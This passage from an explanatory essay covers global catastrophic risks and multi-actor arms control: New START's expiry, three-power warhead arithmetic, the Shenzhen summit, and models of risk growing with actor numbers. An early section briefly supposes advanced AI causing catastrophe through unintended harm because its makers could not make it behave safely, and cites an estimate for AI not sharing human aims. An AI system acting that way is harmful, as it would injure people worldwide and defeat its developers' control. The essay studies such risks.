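# Managing several global catastrophic risks among many states, companies and other actors

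## What are global catastrophic risks, and who has to manage them?

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would severely harm humanity worldwide. Nuclear war and a pandemic from an engineered pathogen are the usual examples. An existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report on diplomacy that Finland's foreign ministry funded, counts a catastrophe that leaves some people alive but unable to rebuild society as existential.

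Researchers have not agreed how much harm counts as "severe". Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster office and the International Science Council, list several thresholds: 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses, a tenth of the world's population (about 800 million people today), and a quarter of it. Covid-19 killed 7 million people on one count and perhaps 20 million on the highest, so it may pass the lowest threshold but falls far short of the others. The 1918 influenza killed 5.4% of humanity at the top estimate of 100 million deaths. Sundaram and Mani call the 10% threshold arbitrary but adopt it because most of the field uses it as shorthand. Hardly any event in recorded history meets it (they accept the Black Death), so researchers cannot calculate the odds from past cases, as insurers do for house fires.

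Disaster specialists break a risk into parts, which PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a UN guide, calls hazard, exposure and vulnerability. When a river floods, the high water is the hazard. A town on the flood plain is exposed to it, unlike a town on a hill. Among towns on the plain, one with mud-walled houses and no warning siren is more vulnerable than one with solid houses and a siren. A town council can reduce this vulnerability by buying a siren, even though it cannot stop the rain.

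Global catastrophic risk also depends on exposure and vulnerability, though the study of existential risk was slow to take this up. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) complained that researchers tended to picture a single dramatic event leading directly to extinction, and proposed studying exposures and vulnerabilities as well. For example, Mani and others, in work that Sundaram and Mani describe, found that an eruption far smaller than a "super-eruption" could do worldwide damage if it struck where shipping lanes and submarine cables are concentrated.

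### How each threat could become worldwide

Some people would probably survive the blast, fire and radiation of an all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia, even in those two countries, according to the Global Priorities Project. The danger to everyone else comes from the smoke of burning cities, which could carry soot into the stratosphere. Rain doesn't wash soot out at that height, so it can stay for years, blocking sunlight and ruining harvests. In one model, 4,000 nuclear weapons cool the planet by around 8°C and stop food production for four to five years. The review *Extinction of the human species* cites estimates by Xia and colleagues of over 2 billion deaths after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. It also cites Reisner and colleagues, who expect less soot and milder effects.

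As Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, scientists largely agree that a great deal of soot at high altitude would cool the Earth. Their main disagreement is about whether the soot would get that high. Ross adds that university scientists tend to expect severe cooling while scientists at the US weapons laboratories tend to doubt it, and he suspects the laboratories' interests play a part. He may be right, but that would not settle how high the smoke would rise. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress ordered, ran no models of its own and found that uncertainty accumulates at every stage from the choice of targets to the effects on society. A UN scientific panel should report in 2027.

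Engineered pandemics worry people because genetic engineering might remove a trade-off that natural diseases face, which is that a germ that kills its hosts quickly has less time to spread. Biologists blame infectious disease for only 31 of the 833 recorded plant and animal extinctions since 1500. However, researchers have already altered a bird flu virus so that it passes through the air between ferrets. A pathogen able to end humanity's prospects would probably have to be extremely lethal, extremely infectious and slow to show symptoms. The Global Priorities Project judged in 2017 that making one was close to impossible, but that judgement is now nine years old, and the technology was already getting cheaper fast at the time.

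The same report describes two routes from advanced AI to catastrophe. A system that outperforms people at every relevant intellectual task could upset the balance between states or help somebody build other dangerous technologies. It could also do enormous unintended harm because its makers had not worked out how to make it behave safely. In 2017, AI outperformed humans only at narrow tasks such as chess. That is no longer true, but people still argue about the same two routes.

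The most likely amounts of warming from climate change are very unlikely to cause extinction. The concern is the small chance of much greater warming. On a medium-high path of emissions, the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman estimate about a 10% chance of 6°C of eventual warming and about a 3% chance of 10°C. Warming of 11 to 12°C would make most of the planet uninhabitable. These figures are old and very uncertain, and they leave out some feedbacks, such as methane from melting permafrost.

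Cutting emissions also works slowly, because warming lags decades behind emissions. This delay has led to interest in solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space, most likely with fine particles in the stratosphere. Most of the evidence that the Global Priorities Project reviewed suggested that a well-run programme would reduce overall damage. But a sudden stop could be catastrophic. If a thick layer of particles were holding back a lot of warming and the spraying ended for more than a few months, that warming would arrive all at once.

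The best-known estimates of how likely such catastrophes are come from the philosopher Toby Ord. In 2020 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 6, with 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Ord stressed how uncertain these numbers were. Baum, one of the critics Sundaram and Mani cite, called them subjective and too loosely tied to the evidence. Cassidy and Mani contrasted Ord's 1 in 10,000 for volcanoes with a figure as high as 1 in 6 for a civilisation-threatening eruption this century. Those two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because civilisation could suffer such an eruption and recover. Still, careful people can produce such different estimates that a government should not rank its spending by them alone.

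There is wider agreement that the larger dangers now come from human activity. This is why it matters who the actors are, since people can negotiate with each other but not with a natural hazard such as an asteroid.

### Who could cause a catastrophe, and who could help prevent one

States that own the technology have the most direct power. Nine states had an estimated total of 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. The United States and Russia held almost 86% of these. China had about 620 and is building more.

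Other states host or supply a technology without controlling its use. Russia is preparing sites in Belarus for nuclear weapons. Britain has its own warheads but is also buying 12 American aircraft to join NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement. A host can refuse a deployment and a supplier can withhold parts, so both have some influence over a danger they could not create by themselves.

Companies and laboratories mostly want to sell a product or publish a result, but they might cause a catastrophe through an accident or through someone else's misuse of what they made. A few armed groups and individuals may want mass death, but they have lacked the means. The Global Priorities Project thought that terrorist groups might "eventually" be able to make a catastrophic pathogen. In the preface to *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the astronomer Martin Rees worries that biological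 or cyber technology could let even one malign person devastate the world. Both statements are about what may become possible, and neither identifies a group that could do it now.

International bodies such as the World Health Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which own none of these weapons, set standards, share information and in some cases carry out inspections. They have only the powers their member states have agreed to give them.

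| Threat | Who could cause it | How firm is the number? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war with thousands of warheads | Two states, the United States and Russia | Firm for the states. Warhead totals are estimates, and scientists dispute the effect on climate. | Kristensen and Korda; Global Priorities Project |
| Nuclear war with roughly 100 warheads | Some of the nine nuclear-armed states | Firm for the nine. Arsenals differ greatly in size, and worldwide famine from so small a war is in dispute. | Kristensen and Korda; *Extinction of the human species* |
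| Engineered pandemic at existential scale | Probably nobody in 2017; later some states and perhaps terrorist groups | Weak. The judgement is old and there is no reliable count. | Global Priorities Project |
| Advanced AI | No agreed number; chiefly the companies that develop the most capable systems, and states | Weak. Experts disagree about whether and when a system could do this. | Global Priorities Project, for the routes to harm only |
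| Extreme climate change | No single actor; the major emitters together | Firm that it takes many. The warming that would follow is uncertain. | Global Priorities Project |
| Solar geoengineering | Possibly one state acting alone | Weak. There is no settled count of able states, and disaster would also require a sudden stop. | Global Priorities Project |

The nuclear rows are the most exact because analysts can watch missile silos and estimate how much plutonium and enriched uranium a country has produced. Even so, the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's usable stockpile at about 4,600 warheads in March 2026, while Kristensen and Korda thought 4,400 more likely. The difference is about a third the size of China's arsenal. Outsiders have much less to count in biology, where a dangerous experiment can take place in an ordinary laboratory.

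### Arms control, non-proliferation, disarmament and safety rules

Arms control, in the strict sense, means agreed limits on weapons, or on their testing, deployment or use, between parties that keep some of those weapons. New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, was one example. People often use the term for every agreement about dangerous technology, which makes it unclear who has to do what. Non-proliferation is the effort to stop more actors from acquiring a weapon or dangerous technology, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main example. The National Academies credit it with helping to limit the growth of nuclear stockpiles, but add that some of its members may have undeclared programmes.

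Disarmament means giving up the weapon. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which non-nuclear states adopted at the United Nations in 2017, would require every nuclear-armed state to do this, but none has joined.

Safety regulation assumes that people will go on using a technology and have good reasons to. It sets rules for how a laboratory must contain a virus, or what a company must test before it releases a product. Biology needs both bans and safety regulation. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons, but a vaccine researcher may need to keep the same virus that someone building a weapon would want. Even full compliance with the ban would not prevent that virus from leaking from the researcher's laboratory.

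### Why states do too little

The Global Priorities Project argues that even if every government understood the risks, they would still spend too little on preventing catastrophes, because protection from catastrophe is a global public good, which benefits everyone, including those who paid nothing for it.

Some invented numbers make the problem plain. Let a worldwide system for detecting new diseases cost $10 billion and save the world $100 billion in expected losses. A country that receives 5% of the benefit gains $5 billion, so if it pays for the system alone it ends up $5 billion worse off. Twenty such countries would each decline, although together they would come out $90 billion ahead. Each would rather free ride, that is, wait for another to pay. (A country with a quarter of the benefit would gain $25 billion and might build the system anyway, which is one reason large powers sometimes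 pay for things that everybody uses.)

A government can get round this problem within its own country by taxing people. No authority can do the same to states, and a state joins a treaty only if it consents. The problem is worse over time because most of the people who would benefit from avoiding extinction are not born yet and cannot vote, while today's voters would have to pay for prevention.

Human psychology also makes these risks harder to manage. The 2017 report describes an experiment in which researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80, $78 and $88. If a hundredfold increase in deaths barely changes what people offer, we can hardly expect voters to distinguish an ordinary disaster from the end of civilisation when they look at a budget.

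States sometimes resist the strong temptation to free ride on others' efforts. The Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, came into force in 1989. Nearly every state has ratified it, although no central body enforced it and the generation that paid for it will not receive many of the benefits. The Global Priorities Project expected the ozone layer to recover by the middle of this century. It is unclear whether states would cooperate in the same way on nuclear weapons or AI, and the project warned that many existential risks may be much harder to manage.

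The public-good argument explains why a state contributes too little to safety, but not why it would pay to increase the danger. According to Kristensen and Korda, all nine nuclear-armed states strengthened their arsenals in 2025. They did so because they expected some advantage from it. Reducing the danger therefore requires these governments to give up something they value, which is a much bigger request than asking them to share the cost of disease monitoring.

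Three problems make such bargains even harder. First, a limit that two governments can negotiate and check is harder to maintain when nine governments or many laboratories must comply. Second, the risks interact. A nuclear war or a pandemic could interrupt solar geoengineering and cause the sudden warming described above. Third, governments have built their institutions one threat at a time. Sundaram and Mani find that rules for particular hazards, though patchy, are clearer than rules for weaknesses that many hazards could expose, such as a food supply that could fail after a war, an eruption or an asteroid strike.

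## What did arms control between two powers rest on, and what changes with a third?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit long-range nuclear weapons, SALT I, in 1972. The last treaty in the series, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. Between those dates, two governments could limit the world's largest arsenals on their own. Some of the conditions that made this possible do not hold with three powers.

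### What made agreement possible

By about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles. Neither side could expect to stay far ahead, so each could accept similar limits without admitting it was weaker. The limits did not have to match exactly. SALT I let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers than the United States, which had more heavy bombers and was further along in fitting several warheads to one missile.

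Both countries were also vulnerable. If either attacked first, the other would still have enough weapons left, many of them on submarines, to destroy the attacker's cities. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. The two governments deliberately preserved this vulnerability through the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed alongside the SALT I limits, in which each agreed to defend no more than two sites against missiles, and later only one. They reasoned that if one side could shoot down missiles, the other would build more.

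Arms control was easier because satellites could count large weapons such as missiles in silos, bombers on runways and submarines in port. SALT I therefore limited launchers, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Warheads are much smaller and can be hidden in bunkers, so the later treaties that limited them needed inspectors.

Governments owned all of these weapons and no company had missiles of its own to sell, so a president who signed a treaty could order the armed forces to carry it out. Only two chains of command mattered much. If American radar had picked up a large missile attack, the president would have known who had almost certainly launched it, and from 1963 a direct line connected Washington to the one government that could say whether the attack was a mistake.

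Britain, France and China also had nuclear weapons by 1964, and Soviet negotiators asked for an allowance for British and French submarines as early as the SALT talks. The superpowers could leave these countries out of their agreements because a few hundred warheads hardly mattered next to tens of thousands.

### How New START worked, and how it ended

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*. "Deployed" roughly meant ready for use, as a warhead on a missile is, so warheads in storage bunkers did not count towards the limit. Each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

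Because of that last rule, outside estimates can exceed 1,550 even if neither country broke the treaty. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated to 2026) includes weapons stored at bomber bases and estimates 1,670 deployed long-range warheads for the United States and 1,796 for Russia. The treaty also excluded all warheads in reserve and Russia's shorter-range weapons, which number about 1,800, so it covered less than half of either country's usable warheads.

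Twice a year the two countries exchanged lists of their missiles, bombers and bases, and they notified each other when they moved a weapon. Each could check the other's lists with up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile and their hosts opened its nose so the inspectors could count the warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

Random sampling can give inspectors a good chance of catching a cheat with only eighteen visits. Suppose a country had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and inspectors looked inside ten missiles a year, chosen at random. The chance that they would miss every overloaded missile is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35%, so they would have about a 65% chance of catching the cheat within a year and an 88% chance within two.

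The inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. The two countries extended the treaty for five years in 2021, but in February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies openly wanted Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits, but the two countries also stopped exchanging data that year, so neither could check the other's numbers as the treaty provided.

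In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Donald Trump did not take up the offer. The day after the treaty lapsed, the Kremlin said that Russian and American officials meeting in Abu Dhabi had agreed on the need to start new talks quickly. By December 2026 no negotiations had begun. The two countries still carry out several Cold War measures to avoid accidents, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, and they agreed in February to restore high-level contact between their armed forces. The public has also lost the official figures for deployed weapons, which Kristensen and Korda used to take from the treaty's declarations and now have to estimate.

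### A mixed record

Arms control worked imperfectly even between two powers. The world's nuclear stockpile kept growing for 14 years after SALT I, peaking at around 70,300 warheads in 1986. SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile.

Most of the reduction since then happened in the 1990s, and Kristensen and colleagues criticise officials who credit more recent agreements. The START I treaty of 1991 surely helped, but nobody can say how many warheads would have been cut without it. The Soviet Union collapsed the same year, and both governments withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without any treaty.

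There was also cheating. Good monitoring could expose a violation but could not force anyone to correct it. The Soviet Union built a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow. American satellites found it in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. Later the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that broke the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia denied this, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

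The treaties also did not prevent crises. In October 1973, 17 months after SALT I, the United States put its forces on worldwide alert during the Arab-Israeli war. Ten years later, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. The treaties were useful because they made each side's forces more predictable and eventually smaller, but the two powers still came close to disaster.

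### The arithmetic of three

Two states that each want at least as many weapons as the other can both be satisfied by holding equal numbers. A third state makes this harder. A cautious government may fear that the other two will join forces, or that it will fight one of them and then face the other with whatever weapons it has left. So it decides that it needs at least as many weapons as the other two combined.

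Call the three arsenals a, b and c. If the first two states both follow this rule, then:

a ≥ b + c

b ≥ a + c

Adding the two lines gives a + b ≥ a + b + 2c, so c must be zero or less. The first two states can therefore both be satisfied only if the third has no weapons. If the third state follows the same rule, none of the three can have weapons.

The newest estimates from Kristensen and colleagues show how this applies to the three largest arsenals. "Usable" warheads are those in military stockpiles, excluding retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

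| State | Usable warheads | Other two combined | Surplus or shortfall | Deployed long-range warheads | Other two combined | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 4,320 | +80 | 1,796 | 1,704 | +92 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,020 | −1,320 | 1,670 | 1,830 | −160 |
| China | 620 | 8,100 | −7,480 | 34 | 3,466 | −3,432 |

Russia has slightly more warheads than the United States and China combined, though the margin is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. The United States has fewer than Russia and China combined. If it built 1,320 more to match them, it would have 5,020, and Russia would need 5,640 to match the United States and China. The United States would then need 6,260, and this could continue indefinitely even if China added no warheads.

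The size of the American shortfall depends heavily on whether one counts deployed weapons or total stockpiles. The gap in deployed weapons is only 160, which the United States could close by loading some of its 1,930 reserve warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. The gap in stockpiles is larger, so the measure people quote will depend on how urgent they want the problem to look.

It also depends on how fast China builds. China probably has the fastest-growing arsenal of the nine nuclear-armed states, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, wrote in February that it had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and would pass 1,000 by 2030. But Kristensen and Korda's estimates rose by only about 20 warheads during 2025. At that pace China would have about 700 at the start of 2030, while at 100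 a year it would have about 1,020.

One year does not reliably predict the next four, and official forecasts have also been too low in the past. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes the then head of US Strategic Command saying in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous American estimate. Schneider, who writes for a hawkish think tank, believes the official numbers are still too low. Yet the Pentagon report he criticises also found that production had slowed.

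### Does a state need to match its rivals?

The arithmetic is correct, but a government can reject the rule behind it, that a state needs as many weapons as its enemies have. If nuclear weapons are meant to deter an attack, a state needs only enough for some to survive one and do unacceptable damage in return.

Suppose a state thinks that 100 warheads landing on an attacker would deter anybody, and that half of its force would survive a first strike and get through. It then needs 200 warheads. To retaliate against two attackers at once, with 100 warheads for each, it needs 400. Those figures don't change when a rival's arsenal grows from 3,000 to 5,000 warheads, unless the extra weapons help the rival destroy more of the state's force before it can fire. Submarines at sea are hard to find, so extra warheads would do little against them. All three states could meet this standard at the same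 time.

This reply seems right to me about deterrence, but military planners often want more than that. If war looks certain, they may want to destroy the enemy's missiles on the ground so that fewer can land. The number of warheads they need then depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy has. Kristensen and Korda relay a US assessment that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. At two warheads per silo, an attacker would need over 200 warheads for those missiles alone, and more if it could not tell the loaded silos from the empty ones. A state that plans this way will find reasons to expand its arsenal whenever a rival builds silos.

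Missile defence can create a similar problem, even for states it isn't aimed at. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying it needed protection against smaller states with missiles. Russia and China objected, and a hypothetical example shows why China would have more to worry about.

Suppose a state has 600 warheads and expects 60 to survive a first strike. Its rival has 100 interceptors, built to defend against a much smaller country. If the rival fires two interceptors at each incoming warhead and each pair always destroys its target, it can stop 50 of the 60, and ten get through. Against a large power with 400 surviving warheads, the same defence would let 350 through.

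The state with 600 warheads could get back to its original 60 deliverable warheads if 110 survived, which would take an arsenal of 1,100. So a defence of 100 interceptors, aimed at another state, could lead it to build 500 more warheads. Its rivals would count those warheads and might respond. Real interceptors fail often, but a government that wants to be sure it can retaliate has to plan for them to work. Decoys or more submarines could be a cheaper answer than more warheads.

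*Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, an analysis on the Polish defence website Portal Obronny, reports that China has made an end to American missile defence one of its conditions for limits. It also says inspections are riskier for China than for the larger powers. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its forces must survive an attack before they can retaliate. Because its arsenal is fairly small, they do this partly by staying hidden. A list of bases like the one Russia and the United States exchanged would show an attacker where to aim. If that is right, China's resistance comes from its strategy, and a more generous offer in negotiations may not remove it.

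However, China's strategy may be changing. Kristensen and Korda think it may now keep up to 34 warheads with its forces in peacetime, whereas it used to store them all separately from their missiles. China is also developing an early-warning system, which could let it launch missiles before an attack destroys them. A country that relies on quick warning has less need to hide its silos but is more likely to launch by mistake.

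### What Washington, Beijing and Moscow want

The United States argues that limits on two countries no longer make sense when a third is free to build. Rubio argued in February that an agreement that ignored China's build-up would leave the United States and its allies less safe. Thomas DiNanno, a senior US arms control official, complained that China's arsenal had no limits, no declarations and no transparency. The difficulty is real, because a treaty with Russia alone would stop the United States from deploying more weapons in response to China.

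Beijing replies that the countries with by far the most weapons should cut first. Its ambassador Shen Jian said in February that China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" because its forces were not on the same scale. He also accused Washington of exaggerating China's expansion to avoid its own duty to disarm. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) quotes a Fox News interview in which Trump said that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. That cut would leave the United States with about 1,700 usable warheads, nearly three times as many as China has.

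China is clearly right about the scale, but its secrecy makes it hard for others to judge how long that will remain true. The request to "cut first" is also hard to accept when China will not say how many weapons it plans to have.

Russia says it respects the Chinese position and wants Britain and France included. At the Doha Forum, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov pointed out that the United States has a military alliance with both countries while Russia has none with China, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports in *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США*. He doubted that returning to the old agreements would be useful and mentioned French plans to extend nuclear deterrence to other European states.

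The United States wants to bring China's arsenal into arms control, and Russia wants to bring in Britain's and France's. These arsenals are similar in size, with 620 usable warheads in China and 515 in Britain and France combined. The three NATO nuclear powers have 2,070 deployed long-range weapons against Russia's 1,796, so Russia can say that it is behind the West, just as the United States can say that it is behind Russia and China together. Britain, France and China would all rather wait, and all three give the reason that their arsenals are small.

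### Accusations of secret nuclear tests

A dispute about testing has made these positions harder to reconcile. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not come into force, bans all nuclear explosions, however small. In February 2026 DiNanno accused China of carrying out explosive tests and hiding them. The main allegation concerns an explosion in June 2020 with a force of about 10 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb was roughly 1,500 times as powerful. China denies the charge and says it is keeping its promise not to test.

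An explosion that small is hard to detect from abroad and even harder to identify. The US official Christopher Yeaw argued at the United Nations on 8 October that the treaty's monitoring system cannot verify a ban on explosions of any size. He also repeated a contested US claim from 2019 that Russia had tested in secret. Diplomats who saw the presentation called it confrontational, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

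Inspections would be the obvious way to settle such a question. Britain, France and the United States proposed in May that the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty discuss better monitoring of tests. In early October CNN reported that Washington had raised the idea of visits to each other's test sites and that China had suggested visits to weapons laboratories. Chinese officials then told the Arms Control Association that they had made no such proposal. There is still no agreed way to check either the accusation or the denial. Russia and the United States also accused each other of violations, but for most of the period after 1987 they had inspectors in each other's country.

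### The October consultations and the Shenzhen summit

Since 2010, those five states have held occasional consultations, called the P5 process, at which officials explain their nuclear policies to each other. Sometimes deputy ministers attend and sometimes technical experts, but never heads of state. The latest round took place in New York in the week of 5 October 2026. France, which chairs the process, had said at the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in April that it wanted to discuss reducing risks, ending production of material for bombs, and bringing the test ban into force. None of the five governments has said publicly what happened at the meeting. The Arms Control Association learned of it from diplomats who would not give their names.

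On 19 November Xi Jinping hosted Putin and Trump in Shenzhen for the three leaders' first summit. They talked for about 80 minutes and issued a four-point declaration. Three points covered United Nations reform, refined fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and added that their countries would talk to each other about lowering nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Those two sentences are all that Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), the official Chinese release, contains on nuclear weapons.

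The declaration sets no date for the dialogue and no limit on any arsenal, and does not mention inspections, testing or missile defence. Putin said it set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association considers the result useful but far from enough. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he points out that all five states made the same statement about nuclear war in January 2022, when they also named a world without nuclear weapons as their goal. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine a few weeks later. The statement goes back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. They followed it with a treaty that destroyed a whole class of missiles, so the statement can lead to arms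 reductions, though it clearly doesn't always.

Eurasia Review's op-ed *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START* takes a more favourable view of the summit. It argues that there is now a channel that includes China, whereas in February, just after the last limits disappeared, there was none. That overstates the change, because China had been in the P5 process for 16 years. But the three leaders' own participation is new, and leaders can give orders that officials at a consultation cannot. The op-ed proposes a sensible test, which is whether the G20 summit in Miami in December names negotiators.

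China may also have softened its position slightly. Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons, as China usually does, but his published remarks left out its usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins any talks. The omission could be a deliberate signal, or the remarks may have left the demand out because they were short.

The news since then has been discouraging. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports that on 20 November the Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among all three countries, though the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer. Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026) reports that six days later the Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said the foreign ministries would continue work on what the leaders had discussed, but that no separate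 three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned yet.

### Smaller steps that three powers could take

The easiest next step may be an agreement to give warning of missile launches, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. The European Council on Foreign Relations notes that Russia already has such agreements with both the United States and China. The United States and China have none with each other, though China voluntarily warned the United States before testing missiles over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. China could also open a centre staffed around the clock to pass on urgent messages, as Russia and the United States have done. On 11 September 2001 the United States used its centre to assure Moscow that the American military alert was not aimed at Russia. Neither step requires China to reveal where its weapons are or accept a smaller number than anyone else.

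Limits are harder to agree on. Kimball wants all five states to freeze the size of their forces while Russia and the United States negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze would stop the build-up, but it would also fix China's stockpile at about a sixth the size of the American one and a seventh the size of the Russian one. China has little reason to agree unless it expects the larger powers to cut their stockpiles soon afterwards.

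The three countries could also each promise to keep no more than 700 missiles and bombers ready for use, the limit New START set for the United States and Russia. The European Council on Foreign Relations discusses this option. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China would stay below 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has. China could then accept the same limit as the others without giving anything up. But each country could face a combined 1,400 launchers from the other two, so the limit would satisfy only governments that no longer insist on matching both rivals at once. The three would also need a way to verify the limit, and China would probably have to disclose more about its forces than it ever has.

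## How does danger grow with the number of actors?

The parity problem among three nuclear powers comes from weapons that governments build on purpose. Danger can also grow with the number of actors when none of them wants a catastrophe, because each one adds another chance of a mistake. How fast it grows depends on what the actors are trying to do, and in a few kinds of problem extra actors make everyone safer.

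### Adding up small chances

Suppose each actor has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that one actor's luck has no bearing on another's. Each actor gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, so all n of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, the chance is about 4.9% for 5 actors and 63% for 100. Adding years has the same effect as adding actors, so the chance is also 63% for two actors over 50 years.

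The 1% is only an illustration, and for nuclear war it looks too high. Nuclear-armed states have had the bomb for a combined total of roughly 500 years, and none has used it in war since 1945. If each state had run a 1% risk every year, the chance of no such use would have been less than 1%. At a 0.1% risk it would have been about 61%, and at 0.01% about 95%. The record is therefore evidence against 1%, but it is too short to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%. There is even less of a record for engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

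Actors also aren't independent. If five laboratories rely on the same faulty air filter, they may all leak in the same year or not at all. If they always fail together, the chance of a leak somewhere is 1% instead of 4.9%. If half of each laboratory's risk comes from a shared fault and half from its own mistakes, the chance is about 3% for five laboratories, and about 40% instead of 63% for 100. But a shared fault could cause several leaks at once and leave nobody able to help.

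Rivalry can also raise p itself. A government with four nuclear-armed neighbours may keep its missiles on higher alert than a government with one. If this raised the yearly risk per state from 1% to 2%, five states would run a combined risk of 9.6%.

Actors also differ in how careful they are. If four of five actors have a risk of 0.1% each and the fifth has a risk of 4.6%, the average is still 1% and the combined risk is still about 5%. Making the reckless actor as careful as the others would cut the total to 0.5%, whereas removing one of the careful actors would hardly change it. Counting actors can therefore mislead a government about where to direct its efforts.

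### Counting pairs

Wars and misunderstandings happen between actors, so it also matters how many relationships there are. Each of n states can have a dispute with n − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice:

n(n − 1)/2

Two states have one relationship between them, three have three, five have ten and nine have 36. A tenth nuclear-armed state would add nine more. The direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 covered the only relationship that mattered much at the time, but nine states would need 36 lines to connect every pair.

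Most of those pairs, such as Britain and France, are not dangerous. A rough list of the tense ones would include seven: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea; Britain and France with Russia; and India with Pakistan and China. If each pair had a 0.1% chance of war in a year, the combined risk would be 0.7% for seven pairs and 3.5% for 36. The formula gives only the number of pairs, and identifying the dangerous ones requires knowledge of their politics.

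Counting pairs can also understate the danger. Britain, France and the United States are allies, so a war between Russia and any one of them would probably involve all three.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the Earth by putting particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, which affects them all. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, whether it happens depends on the most optimistic actor, so it happens too often. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

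In their model, every government wants what is best for the world. Each estimates the project's value with some random error. The errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A government acts if its estimate is above zero.

Suppose the project's true value is −1, so it is harmful. A single government has about a 16% chance of overestimating the value by enough to go ahead. With four governments, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and with twenty it is about 97%. The average of the twenty estimates would probably be close to the truth, but each government acts on its own estimate.

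One of their historical cases is the release of rabbits in Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, and many people could have released some. In 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, expecting them to do little harm. They multiplied and ruined huge areas of farmland.

Extra actors don't cause this problem when a project is beneficial, because it is then good that somebody will almost certainly do it. When every actor has a veto, however, the group does too little, because the most pessimistic judgement decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

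The same model can be used to compare ways of deciding. The figures below are for five governments, a harmful project with a value of −1 and a useful one with a value of +1.

| Who decides | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead | Chance that the useful project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one government | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| One government chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
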